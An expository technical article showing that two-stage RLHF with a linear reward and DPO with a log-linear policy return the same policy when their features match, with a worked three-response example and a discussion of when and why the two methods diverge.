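# When a Linear Reward Model and a Log-Linear Policy Share Features: Equivalence and Divergence of Two-Stage RLHF and DPO

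## Two ways to learn a policy from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments because they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. The standard method has two stages. In the first, the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score, so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher. In the second, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for departing from the starting model.

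*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method of the same name (DPO) that drops the separate reward model and fits the language model to the judgments in one step. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to build open versions of the full pipeline. People didn't find data and settings that worked until the autumn, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then led to much more research.

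Rafailov's group derived DPO from the two-stage method using an assumption about which policies are available. Under that assumption the two methods should end at the same policy, but real language models do not satisfy it. In the simplest setting for studying the consequences, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and the policy's log-probabilities also come from weighted sums of features. If the reward and policy use the same features, the two methods return the same policy because they solve the same logistic regression. If the features differ, the methods can return different policies, and which does better depends on whether the reward or the policy lacks features.

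### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A prompt x is the text a user gives a model, and a response y is the text the model returns. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person preferred. The preferred response is y_w and the other is y_l. In the usual pipeline, both responses come from a model that has had some supervised training on good answers. The same model then serves as the reference policy π_ref, the fixed starting point for later training.

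Both methods need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a true reward r⋆(x,y) that nobody observes, and

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r⋆(x,y) − r⋆(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a reward difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near 1. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the Bradley-Terry model to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In another common form, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The reward is then the logarithm of the strength.

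Equivalently, log-odds add up under the model. The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and the model makes the log-odds that y beats y′ exactly r⋆(x,y) − r⋆(x,y′). So the log-odds of a over b, plus those of b over c, equal those of a over c. Hamilton and colleagues also give Good's 1955 argument for the converse, that requiring log-odds to add up in this way leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Because of this additivity, the model cannot fit people who tend to choose a over b, b over c and c over a, whatever the rewards.

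### Fitting a linear reward

A feature map φ turns a prompt and a response into a list of d numbers. The linear reward with weights ω is

r_ω(x,y) = ωᵀφ(x,y),

the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use this form and note that the features usually come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. This is close to practice, where developers often build a reward model by putting one linear layer on top of a fine-tuned language model. It isn't quite the same, though. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Zhu's group takes as its example, training can change the features as well as the final weights. The theory holds the features fixed for simplicity.

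Maximum likelihood picks the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. With the Bradley–Terry model, that means minimizing

L(ω) = −average of log σ(ωᵀ[φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l)]) over the data.

A statistician would recognize this as logistic regression without an intercept. The input for each comparison is the difference between two feature vectors, and the features enter in no other way. The loss is convex, so any point where its gradient vanishes is a minimum. That condition has a readable form:

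Σ (observed share of wins − predicted probability) × (feature difference) = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs and each pair counts as often as people compared it. If some choice of weights reproduces every observed share, the fit matches them all, however the comparisons are spread over the pairs. If no choice does, because the features are too few or because the log-odds of the observed shares do not add up, the fit has to trade one pair's error against another's, and the number of comparisons on each pair then starts to matter.

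The minimum may not exist. If a response has its own free weight and never loses a comparison, raising that weight always improves the fit, so the estimate diverges to infinity. For models with one strength per item, Hamilton and colleagues cite a condition from Ford that rules this out. It requires that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first.

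Even when a minimum exists, the weights may not be unique. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward changes the rewards of both responses in a comparison by the same amount. Their difference and every predicted probability stay the same, so no amount of comparison data can reveal the added term. The features can also include such a term. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the first weight has no effect on any comparison. Among the weight vectors that fit equally well, they keep those whose entries sum to zero. This normalization is a convention and adds no information about what people prefer.

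### The KL-regularized objective and the Gibbs policy

Suppose the first stage has produced a reward r. The second stage looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

V(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is expected reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Their experiments use β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

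Developers normally carry out this stage with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses and nudges the policy toward the better ones. If the policy may be any distribution at all, however, the answer has a closed form. Start by putting the two terms under one sum:

V(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Since r(x,y) equals β log exp(r(x,y)/β), the bracket is a single logarithm:

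V(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution. It isn't, because it need not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. Let

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) and π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting gives

V(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

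The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive and equals zero only at π = π_r, so the Gibbs policy π_r is the unique maximizer. The probability it assigns to each response is proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(r/β). This favors responses with higher rewards, and more strongly when β is smaller.

Prompt-only terms cancel here as well. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the policy doesn't change. Two rewards that differ only by a prompt-only term therefore give the same comparison probabilities and the same final policy, and Rafailov and colleagues treat them as one equivalence class.

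### From the Gibbs policy to the DPO loss

The formula for the Gibbs policy also works in reverse. Take logarithms, solve for the reward, and the result is

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is a nuisance to compute, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so comparisons never see it. What remains is the implicit reward of a policy:

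r_π(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model in place of an explicit one and applies maximum likelihood to the policy itself. The loss is

L_DPO(π) = −average of log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

DPO doesn't require a reward network or fresh samples from the policy during training. Its gradient raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and gives more weight to pairs that the current implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

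Because π sums to 1, the sum over y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r_π(x,y)/β) is always 1 for an implicit reward, but it need not be for an arbitrary reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as π_ref gives every response a positive probability, each equivalence class contains exactly one reward that meets this constraint, and that reward is the implicit reward of some policy. The constraint therefore excludes no equivalence class and, like the zero-sum rule for weights, only picks one representative from each.

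### What the derivation takes for granted

That proof requires the policy class to contain a policy for every reward. Rafailov's group explicitly assumes "a general non-parametric policy class" in the appendix that derives the Gibbs policy, meaning that π may be any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a class tabular and notes that language models are not tabular, since they have far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds that reward models are also limited, often in different ways. It gives the example of InstructGPT, where the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

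A log-linear policy is about the simplest restricted class. It has its own feature map ψ and its own weights θ:

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(θᵀψ(x,y)) / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) exp(θᵀψ(x,y′)).

The log-linear policy equals the reference policy when all weights are zero, and increasing a weight shifts probability toward responses with more of the corresponding feature. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards and log-linear policies in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. Their definition of a log-linear policy omits the factor π_ref, and they write μ for the reference policy.

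Shi and colleagues define each method more carefully for restricted reward and policy classes. Two-stage RLHF first picks the reward in the reward class that best fits the comparisons, then picks the policy in the policy class that maximizes the KL-regularized objective for that reward. DPO picks the policy in the policy class whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons. A reward class is realizable if it contains the true reward, and a policy class is realizable if it contains the optimal policy. Otherwise, the class is misspecified.

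The identity V(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r) shows why the two methods are no longer guaranteed to agree if the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward lies outside the policy class. Two-stage RLHF then returns the policy in the class with the smallest average KL divergence from that Gibbs policy, while DPO minimizes prediction error on pairs of responses. Even if both measures are zero at the same policy, they may have different minimizers over a class that excludes it.

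### An example with three responses

The following example, small enough to check by hand, adapts a construction by Gopalan and colleagues, who use three responses with rewards (2, 3, 1). Subtracting 1 from each reward is a shift that depends only on the prompt, so (1, 2, 0) describes the same preferences. Their version has a large β and many more comparisons on one pair than on the others. Here β = 1 and all pairs are compared equally often, so neither an extreme penalty nor unbalanced data can explain a disagreement between the two methods.

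There is one prompt and there are three responses, a1, a2 and a3. The reference policy is uniform.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Wide features | Narrow feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1/3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| a2 | 2 | 1/3 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| a3 | 0 | 1/3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The wide features are the indicators of a1 and a2. An indicator of a3 is unnecessary because fixing its reward at zero removes the prompt-only term and excludes no preferences. A linear reward on the wide features reproduces the true rewards when the weights are 1 and 2. A log-linear policy on the same features can represent any distribution that gives all three responses positive probability.

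The narrow feature is much more restrictive. A log-linear policy built on it has probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so raising the probability of a1 lowers that of a2, and vice versa. A linear reward built on it puts a1 and a2 equally far from a3 on opposite sides, so their rewards must sum to twice the reward of a3, even after adding a constant. The true rewards of a1 and a2 sum to 3 rather than the required 0, so the narrow reward class is misspecified. The narrow policy class is also misspecified, because the Gibbs policy for the true rewards violates the corresponding rule for log-probabilities.

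Comparisons are unlimited and spread equally across pairs. Drawing both responses independently from the uniform reference policy and discarding draws where the two are identical would give the same balance. With unlimited data, the observed share of wins on each pair equals its Bradley–Terry probability, so there is no sampling noise.

| Comparison | Reward difference | Probability that the first wins | Difference in wide features | Difference in narrow feature |
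|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 over a2 | −1 | 0.269 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| a1 over a3 | 1 | 0.731 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| a2 over a3 | 2 | 0.881 | (0, 1) | −1 |

We can check this with the additive rule for log-odds. The log-odds of a2 over a1 and of a1 over a3 are both 1, so the log-odds of a2 over a3 should be 2, and σ(2) is about 0.881.

For any candidate reward, explicit or implicit, let d be the difference it assigns to a pair and p the probability in the table. The loss to minimize is then the average over the three pairs of

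−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Two-stage RLHF minimizes this loss over linear rewards and then optimizes a policy. DPO minimizes it over the implicit rewards of log-linear policies. Each can use either the wide or the narrow features, giving four combinations of reward class and policy class.

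## Why shared features make the two methods one regression

The reward and the policy use the same feature map in two of these four combinations, wide with wide and narrow with narrow. Two-stage RLHF and DPO then return the same policy, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra.

Let φ = ψ, and write ψ for both. Suppose both methods use the same comparisons, the same β and the same reference policy, which gives every response positive probability, and suppose the weights can take any real values. Then θ minimizes the DPO loss if and only if ω = βθ minimizes the reward loss, and the second stage of RLHF, run on the reward with weights ω, returns π_θ.

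### The proof

Call the denominator of the log-linear policy Z_θ(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(θᵀψ(x,y)). Dividing the policy by π_ref and taking logarithms gives

log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = θᵀψ(x,y) − log Z_θ(x).

Multiplying by β turns the left side into the implicit reward:

r_πθ(x,y) = βθᵀψ(x,y) − β log Z_θ(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels in every comparison:

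r_πθ(x,y) − r_πθ(x,y′) = βθᵀ[ψ(x,y) − ψ(x,y′)].

A linear reward with weights ω assigns the same pair the difference ωᵀ[ψ(x,y) − ψ(x,y′)]. The two differences agree when ω = βθ, so

L_DPO(π_θ) = −average of log σ(βθᵀ[ψ(x,y_w) − ψ(x,y_l)]) = L(βθ).

This equality holds at every θ and for each comparison, so the two losses are the same function with its axes rescaled by β. Multiplication by β maps the space of weight vectors one-to-one onto itself, so the minimizers correspond, and ω̂ = βθ̂.

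That settles the first stage of RLHF. The second stage receives the fitted reward ω̂ᵀψ(x,y), whose Gibbs policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(ω̂ᵀψ(x,y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) exp(θ̂ᵀψ(x,y)).

This is the log-linear policy with weights θ̂. The Gibbs policy is the unique best policy among all distributions over responses, so it is also the unique best among log-linear policies. The second stage therefore returns π_θ̂, which is the DPO policy.

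The proof uses the shared features twice, first to show that the two losses are equal and then to show that the Gibbs policy lies in the policy class. The second step holds for any reward weights ω, not just the fitted ones, because the second stage only divides ω by β.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) give the closest published result to this identity in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. They study preference labels randomized for privacy or deliberately corrupted, and they reduce both methods to estimating the parameter of a logistic regression on feature differences. For RLHF, the parameter is the true reward's weight vector. For DPO, it is β(θ⋆ − θ_sft), where θ⋆ belongs to the optimal policy and θ_sft to the reference policy. The θ_sft term appears because their log-linear policy class omits the factor π_ref. If the class includes that factor, the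 reference policy has θ = 0 and the parameter becomes βθ⋆.

Their statement is narrower than the equality of losses because it concerns the true parameter behind the labels, so it assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the classes contain the truth. The RLHF they analyze maximizes estimated reward, or a deliberately pessimistic estimate of it, with no KL penalty. Their two methods share a regression but generally produce different policies.

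The identity also shows that the DPO loss is convex in θ, because the logistic regression loss is convex. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that the DPO loss is generally non-convex for other policy classes, and that a tabular policy is a log-linear policy with one indicator feature per response. The result above therefore covers the original setting of Rafailov's group, as well as the wide features of the running example.

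### Ties and missing minima

The claim covers a set of minimizers because the comparisons may not determine unique weights. Suppose people in the running example compared only a1 with a3. The second wide weight would then never enter either loss, so every value of it would fit equally well. The choice of value matters because this weight sets the probability of a2, whereas adding a prompt-only term to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The two methods still have the same set of optimal policies, but they could return different policies from that set. A rule such as "take the shortest weight vector" makes them return the same policy, because multiplying by β does not change which vector is shortest.

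When no minimum exists, both losses keep falling in the same direction forever, and what each method returns depends on when training stops.

### What the proof does not need

The proof uses the comparisons only as a fixed list of feature differences, which is the same for both methods, and assumes nothing about where the labels came from. The result therefore holds for any number of comparisons, even if the list omits most pairs of responses. It also holds when the true reward is not linear in the features, or when no true reward exists. Both methods fit a Bradley–Terry model, but the result does not require people's preferences to follow that model.

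The clearest violation is a cycle. Suppose people compare each pair ten times, and a1 beats a2 seven times, a2 beats a3 seven times, and a3 beats a1 seven times. Each response wins 10 of its 20 comparisons. With the wide features, zero weights satisfy the condition for a minimum, because each response's extra wins on one pair cancel its extra losses on the other. The reward model therefore gives all three responses the same reward, and the second stage leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO also stays at the reference policy.

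The model also fails in a more realistic case, when people disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. The win probabilities pooled across people generally do not fit any single Bradley–Terry model. An appendix shows that, for a finite set of such comparisons, writing the policy as π_ref exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is its implicit reward, and substituting this into the DPO loss gives the reward model's loss. The DPO policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), where r is the fitted reward, and the RLHF policy with penalty λ is proportional to π_ref exp(r/λ), so the two coincide when β = λ. The paper allows the policy to be any distribution over a finite set of responses to one prompt, which corresponds to the wide features.

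Gölz and colleagues add that the fitted reward is not the average of people's rewards. Suppose half the people rate a1 above a3 by 4 and the other half rate a3 above a1 by 2, so a1 leads by 1 on average. The first group picks a1 with probability 0.982 and the second with probability 0.119, which makes 0.551 overall. The log-odds of 0.551 are about 0.20. With unlimited comparisons of only these two responses, a reward model therefore puts a1 ahead by 0.20 instead of 1, and so does DPO's implicit reward. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not evidence that either has recovered the average reward.

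A reference policy that strongly disfavors a response can outweigh its higher reward, but this affects RLHF and DPO alike. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the equivalence described above, because it states that the two methods optimize equivalent objectives only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response of every pair a higher probability than the other. That condition fails in the running example if the reference policy changes to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) while the rewards and β stay the same. The Gibbs policy for the true rewards becomes (0.854, 0.129, 0.017), which favors a1 over a2 although people prefer a2 73% of the time. DPO on the wide features still fits the weights (1, 2) to the same comparisons, and multiplying exp(1), exp(2) and 1 by the new reference probabilities and normalizing gives the same policy.

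The argument relies on an identity in the paper's own equations. The optimal policy's log-ratio for a pair equals the reference policy's log-ratio plus the reward difference divided by β, whatever the sign of the total. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF, too, can produce a policy that gives higher probability to the response people like less. Their condition identifies when the policy shared by both methods ranks responses as people do. That is a reasonable concern, but it is about the KL-regularized objective itself.

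They also argue that DPO's gradient is weak when the reference policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one, so the policy can get stuck during training. For log-linear policies, the loss is convex, so it has no local minimum that isn't global. A poor reference policy also doesn't weaken the gradient at the start of training. The policy then equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the factor that weights each comparison in the gradient is σ(0) = 1/2.

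### Why the second-stage prompts do not matter

DPO needs only the prompts in the comparison data. The second stage of RLHF also needs prompts, but developers can draw them from elsewhere. The choice of prompts generally affects the result, because a restricted policy uses the same weights at every prompt. If improving the policy at one prompt makes it worse at another, the best compromise depends on how often each prompt appears.

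With shared features, the weights ω̂/β give the Gibbs policy at every prompt, so they maximize the objective for each prompt without any compromise between prompts. They therefore also maximize any average of those objectives, however the developer samples the prompts.

The second stage, however, determines the policy only at the prompts it includes. If a feature never varies between responses to the same prompt, its weight has no effect on the second-stage objective, and an optimizer could leave it at any value. The policy would still match DPO's on the second-stage prompts but might differ on others. This cannot happen if the second-stage prompts are varied enough to determine every feature's weight.

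### The same argument without linearity

Linearity made the algebra short, but the argument needs only that the reward class consist of the implicit rewards of the policy class, up to prompt-only terms. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they fit the same reward. Suppose DPO returns π̂. The fitted reward is β log(π̂/π_ref) plus, possibly, a prompt-only term, and its Gibbs policy is proportional to

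π_ref(y|x) exp(log(π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) = π̂(y|x).

The second stage gets back the policy that DPO found, and that policy belongs to the class by construction.

Shi and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 6, for the case in which the reward class misses the true reward and the policy class misses the optimal policy. They call such matching classes isomorphic. Their proof has the same two steps: equal classes give equal fitted rewards, and each method's policy is the best in its class for its own reward. They state it for unlimited data, with both responses drawn from the reference policy, though neither step depends on these conditions. DPO's derivation assumed a policy class that could represent any policy, but the equivalence also holds for a limited policy class, as long as the reward class is limited in exactly the same way.

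*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) had already proved two versions for finite data, with β = 1. Both match a policy class to the rewards log π(y|x), which leave out the reference policy. Theorem 2.2 also drops the reference policy from training, so an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses, replaces the KL penalty. The two methods then agree whenever the classes match. Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy but also assumes that the policy class contains two policies, each the best among all possible policies by its own criterion: the one that best fits the comparisons when log π serves as the reward, and the one that minimizes the DPO loss.

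The extra assumption comes from how the reward class is defined. If the fitted reward is log π̂, its Gibbs policy is proportional to π_ref π̂, and a restricted class that contains π̂ may not contain this product. DPO also searches over functions of the form log π − log π_ref, which may be a different set from the reward class. Defining the reward class as the ratios log(π/π_ref) removes both problems, so the assumption is no longer needed. In the narrow case of the running example, the best unrestricted policy is the wide one, which is not in the narrow class, so Theorem 2.3 does not apply. Proposition 6 still applies. Theorem 2.2 also applies, because with a uniform reference policy the KL penalty and the entropy bonus differ only by a constant.

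Swamy and colleagues describe the result geometrically. Fitting a reward projects the data onto the reward class by finding the member with the smallest KL divergence from the data. The second stage projects the resulting Gibbs policy onto the policy class. If that policy is already in the class, the second projection leaves it unchanged. In statistical terms, a maximum-likelihood fit doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized.

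Because the equivalence holds on finite data, the two methods have the same sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy. Shi and colleagues remark that the methods do not differ in the linear bandit, their name for a linear reward and a log-linear policy on shared features. They write the reward as βθᵀψ, so both methods estimate the same θ. Since the losses are equal, the two estimates are also equal on any data set where the loss has a unique minimum, which is a stronger result than equal error rates. This holds for plain maximum likelihood, but a penalty on the weights can change it.

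### The running example with matching features

With wide features, the weights (1, 2) reproduce the true rewards, so the reward model fits the comparisons exactly. The second stage exponentiates the three rewards to get 2.718, 7.389 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.107, to get the policy (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). Its expected reward is 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × 2 = 1.575, compared with 1 for the uniform reference policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.266, so the regularized objective is 1.309, the highest value any policy can reach.

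DPO fits the three log-odds with β(θ₁ − θ₂), βθ₁ and βθ₂. With β = 1, the solution is θ = (1, 2), which gives the same policy as RLHF. With β = 0.5, the reward weights are still (1, 2), because the first stage does not use β, but the DPO weights double to (2, 4). The second stage of RLHF divides the rewards by 0.5, so both methods return the policy (0.117, 0.867, 0.016).

**Narrow feature.** Now the reward has a single weight ω and gives the responses rewards of ω, −ω and 0. No ω matches all three shares, so we need the condition for a minimum:

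2[0.269 − σ(2ω)] + [0.731 − σ(ω)] − [0.881 − σ(−ω)] = 0.

Substituting σ(−ω) = 1 − σ(ω) and collecting terms leaves

σ(2ω) + σ(ω) = 0.694.

The left side increases with ω and equals 1 at ω = 0, so the solution is negative. At ω = −0.426 the two terms are 0.299 and 0.395, which sum to 0.694. The fitted rewards are therefore (−0.426, 0.426, 0), and their Gibbs policy is proportional to (0.653, 1.531, 1). Dividing by the sum, 3.184, gives the probabilities (0.205, 0.481, 0.314), with an expected reward of 0.205 + 2 × 0.481 = 1.167. DPO solves the same equation with βθ in place of ω and gets θ = −0.426.

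| Policy | a1 | a2 | a3 | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Both methods, narrow feature | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.167 |
| Both methods, wide features | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.575 |

The narrow fit ranks the best response first but reverses the order of the other two. It predicts that a1 beats a3 with probability 0.395, but the true probability is 0.731, so the policy makes a3 more likely than a1. The fit needed a negative weight to rank a2 above a1, and any negative weight also ranks a3 above a1.

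This compromise depends on how often people compare each pair. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted win probabilities have the smallest total KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. With shared features, the fitted reward model minimizes the same weighted sum. If almost all comparisons were between a1 and a3, the learned weight would approach 1, the log-odds of that pair. The policy would approach (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) and its expected reward 0.845, which is worse than not training. Gopalan and colleagues present this reversal as a failure of DPO, in contrast to RLHF with an accurately learned reward. But RLHF would reach the same policy if its reward model were limited to the narrow feature, so its advantage in that comparison comes from a reward model with features that the policy lacks.

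## How much the features and the reference policy may differ

The equivalence requires the two feature maps to produce the same set of functions, up to terms that depend only on the prompt, but the features themselves can differ. For example, if a developer multiplies every reward feature by ten, the reward model can still produce exactly the same rewards with weights a tenth as large. The reference policy matters too, because some papers build it into the policy class and others leave it out.

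### The exact condition

Let the reward use features φ and the policy features ψ, and keep the factor π_ref in the policy class for now. The Gibbs policy for the reward ωᵀφ is proportional to π_ref exp(ωᵀφ/β), and a log-linear policy is proportional to π_ref exp(θᵀψ). They are the same policy exactly when

ωᵀφ(x,y) = βθᵀψ(x,y) + k(x)

for some prompt-only term k. Whatever weights the first stage returns, a matching θ exists if there are a matrix M and a vector c(x), which depends only on the prompt, such that

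φ(x,y) = Mψ(x,y) + c(x) for every prompt and response.

Multiplying both sides of the condition by ωᵀ gives the reward as (Mᵀω)ᵀψ + ωᵀc(x), so θ = Mᵀω/β gives the matching policy. The condition is also necessary for every ω to have a match. If one reward weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the reward equals a single reward feature, which must then be a weighted sum of policy features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The weights in each reward feature's sum form the corresponding row of M.

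This makes every linear reward the implicit reward of some policy. For every implicit reward to also be a linear reward, we need ψ(x,y) = Nφ(x,y) + c′(x) for some matrix N. If both equations hold, the two classes of rewards are the same up to terms that depend only on the prompt, so both methods return the same policy by the earlier argument for matching classes. If only one holds, one method can represent preferences that the other cannot, and the policies can differ.

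The vector c may vary between prompts, but M must stay the same. Suppose φ = ψ at one prompt and φ = −ψ at another. The two feature maps allow the same rewards at either prompt alone but not across both, because a positive reward weight favors responses with larger ψ at the first prompt and smaller ψ at the second, while a positive policy weight favors larger ψ at both.

The condition must also cover responses that nobody compared. In the running example, suppose people compare only a1 with a3, the reward has one feature with values (1, 0, 0) on the three responses, and the policy has the narrow feature (1, −1, 0). Both features are 1 higher on a1 than on a3, so with β = 1 the reward model and DPO both fit a weight of 1. But the fitted reward is the same for a2 and a3, and the only policy in the narrow class that gives them equal probability is the uniform one. The second stage of RLHF therefore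 compromises at θ ≈ 0.60, while DPO gives θ = 1.

If the reward and policy classes match, the two methods agree on every data set, apart from the ties and missing minima discussed earlier. They can also agree on particular data when the classes don't match. Shi and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, both methods reach the optimal policy whenever the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, even if the classes differ elsewhere.

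### Changes that do no harm

In the versions below, the policy keeps the wide features and only the reward features change. Each version fits the comparisons exactly and leads to the same policy, (0.245, 0.665, 0.090).

| Reward features | a1 | a2 | a3 | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the policy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Multiplied by 10 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.2) |
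| Sum and difference | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| With an indicator of a3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |

The second and third rows use an invertible M, so N is simply its inverse. Rotating the features is harmless for the same reason.

In the last row, the reward has three features and the policy has two. The extra feature is redundant, since the indicator of a3 equals 1 minus the other two indicators, and the 1 goes into c(x). The weights are no longer unique, so the table gives the ones that sum to zero. Every other solution adds the same number to all three weights, which leaves reward differences unchanged. A match therefore doesn't require equal numbers of features, and equal numbers don't guarantee a match either.

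The narrow feature can also appear in other forms. For example, a feature with values (2, 0, 1) is the same as (1, −1, 0) with 1 added to each value.

### A published version of the condition

Nika and colleagues state a condition of this kind in Lemma 4.1, which is meant to guarantee that the optimal policy for a linear reward is log-linear. They arrange the features in matrices Φ and Ψ, with one row per feature and one column per prompt–response pair. The lemma assumes that the true reward is linear, that the reference policy is log-linear, and that the column space of Φ (all weighted sums of its columns) lies inside the column space of Ψ.

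The proof, in Appendix J, needs a different containment. It looks for policy weights θ* that solve

Ψᵀ(θ* − θ_μ) = Φᵀω*,

where θ_μ holds the weights of the reference policy and ω* those of the true reward. This is one equation per prompt–response pair. The left side can be any weighted sum of the rows of Ψ, and the right side is a weighted sum of the rows of Φ. A solution for every ω* therefore requires the row space of Φ to lie inside the row space of Ψ. The lemma would be right if the matrices had one row per pair, so the likeliest explanation is a mix-up between a matrix and its transpose. Gopalan and colleagues lay out their matrix of policy gradients in the same way, with one column per pair, and correctly use the column space of its transpose.

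A small example satisfies all of the lemma's assumptions but not its conclusion. The reward model has one feature, with values (1, 0, 0) on the three responses, and the policy has one feature, with values (0, 1, 0). Each feature matrix is a single nonzero row, so both column spaces are the whole real line and the printed condition holds. The row spaces, however, share only the zero vector. The true reward is (1, 0, 0), β = 1, and the reference policy is uniform, which is log-linear with zero weights. The optimal policy is then (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). No policy in the class can match it, because every policy in the class is proportional to (1, e^θ, 1) and so gives a1 and a3 the same probability.

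The appendix version of the lemma adds the assumption that the optimal policy is log-linear. This assumption excludes the counterexample, but it is also what the lemma should prove. The paper makes the same assumption throughout the part that contains the lemma, so the error bounds there do not depend on the faulty condition.

The right side of the equation above should also be corrected to Φᵀω*/β, because the Gibbs policy divides the reward by β. This doesn't affect whether a solution exists, but it does affect the solution's size. Nika's group also limits the length of the policy weights to B, so with a small β the required weights can exceed that limit even if the features match.

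The equation also leaves out the prompt-only term. A prompt-only term never changes the optimal policy, so the two sides need to agree only up to a constant for each prompt. Without this constant, even the row-space condition is too strict. It excludes the three-indicator reward in the table, because (0, 0, 1) is not a weighted sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

The fix is to add one row to Ψ for each prompt, with 1 for that prompt's responses and 0 elsewhere. The exact condition is then that every row of Φ is a weighted sum of the rows of the enlarged Ψ. This holds when appending the rows of Φ to the enlarged Ψ does not raise its rank. For the wide policy features, the enlarged matrix has rank 3, the maximum with three responses, so any reward features satisfy the condition. For the narrow feature, it has rank 2, and appending the reward feature (1, 0, 0) raises the rank to 3, so that feature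 fails the condition.

### A reference policy inside the class

So far, the policy class has included π_ref as a factor. Nika et al., Zhou et al., and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, leave it out. All three papers assume that the reference policy belongs to the resulting class, so π_ref = π_θ0 for some weights θ0. This assumption is natural if training starts from the reference policy and adjusts the same weights.

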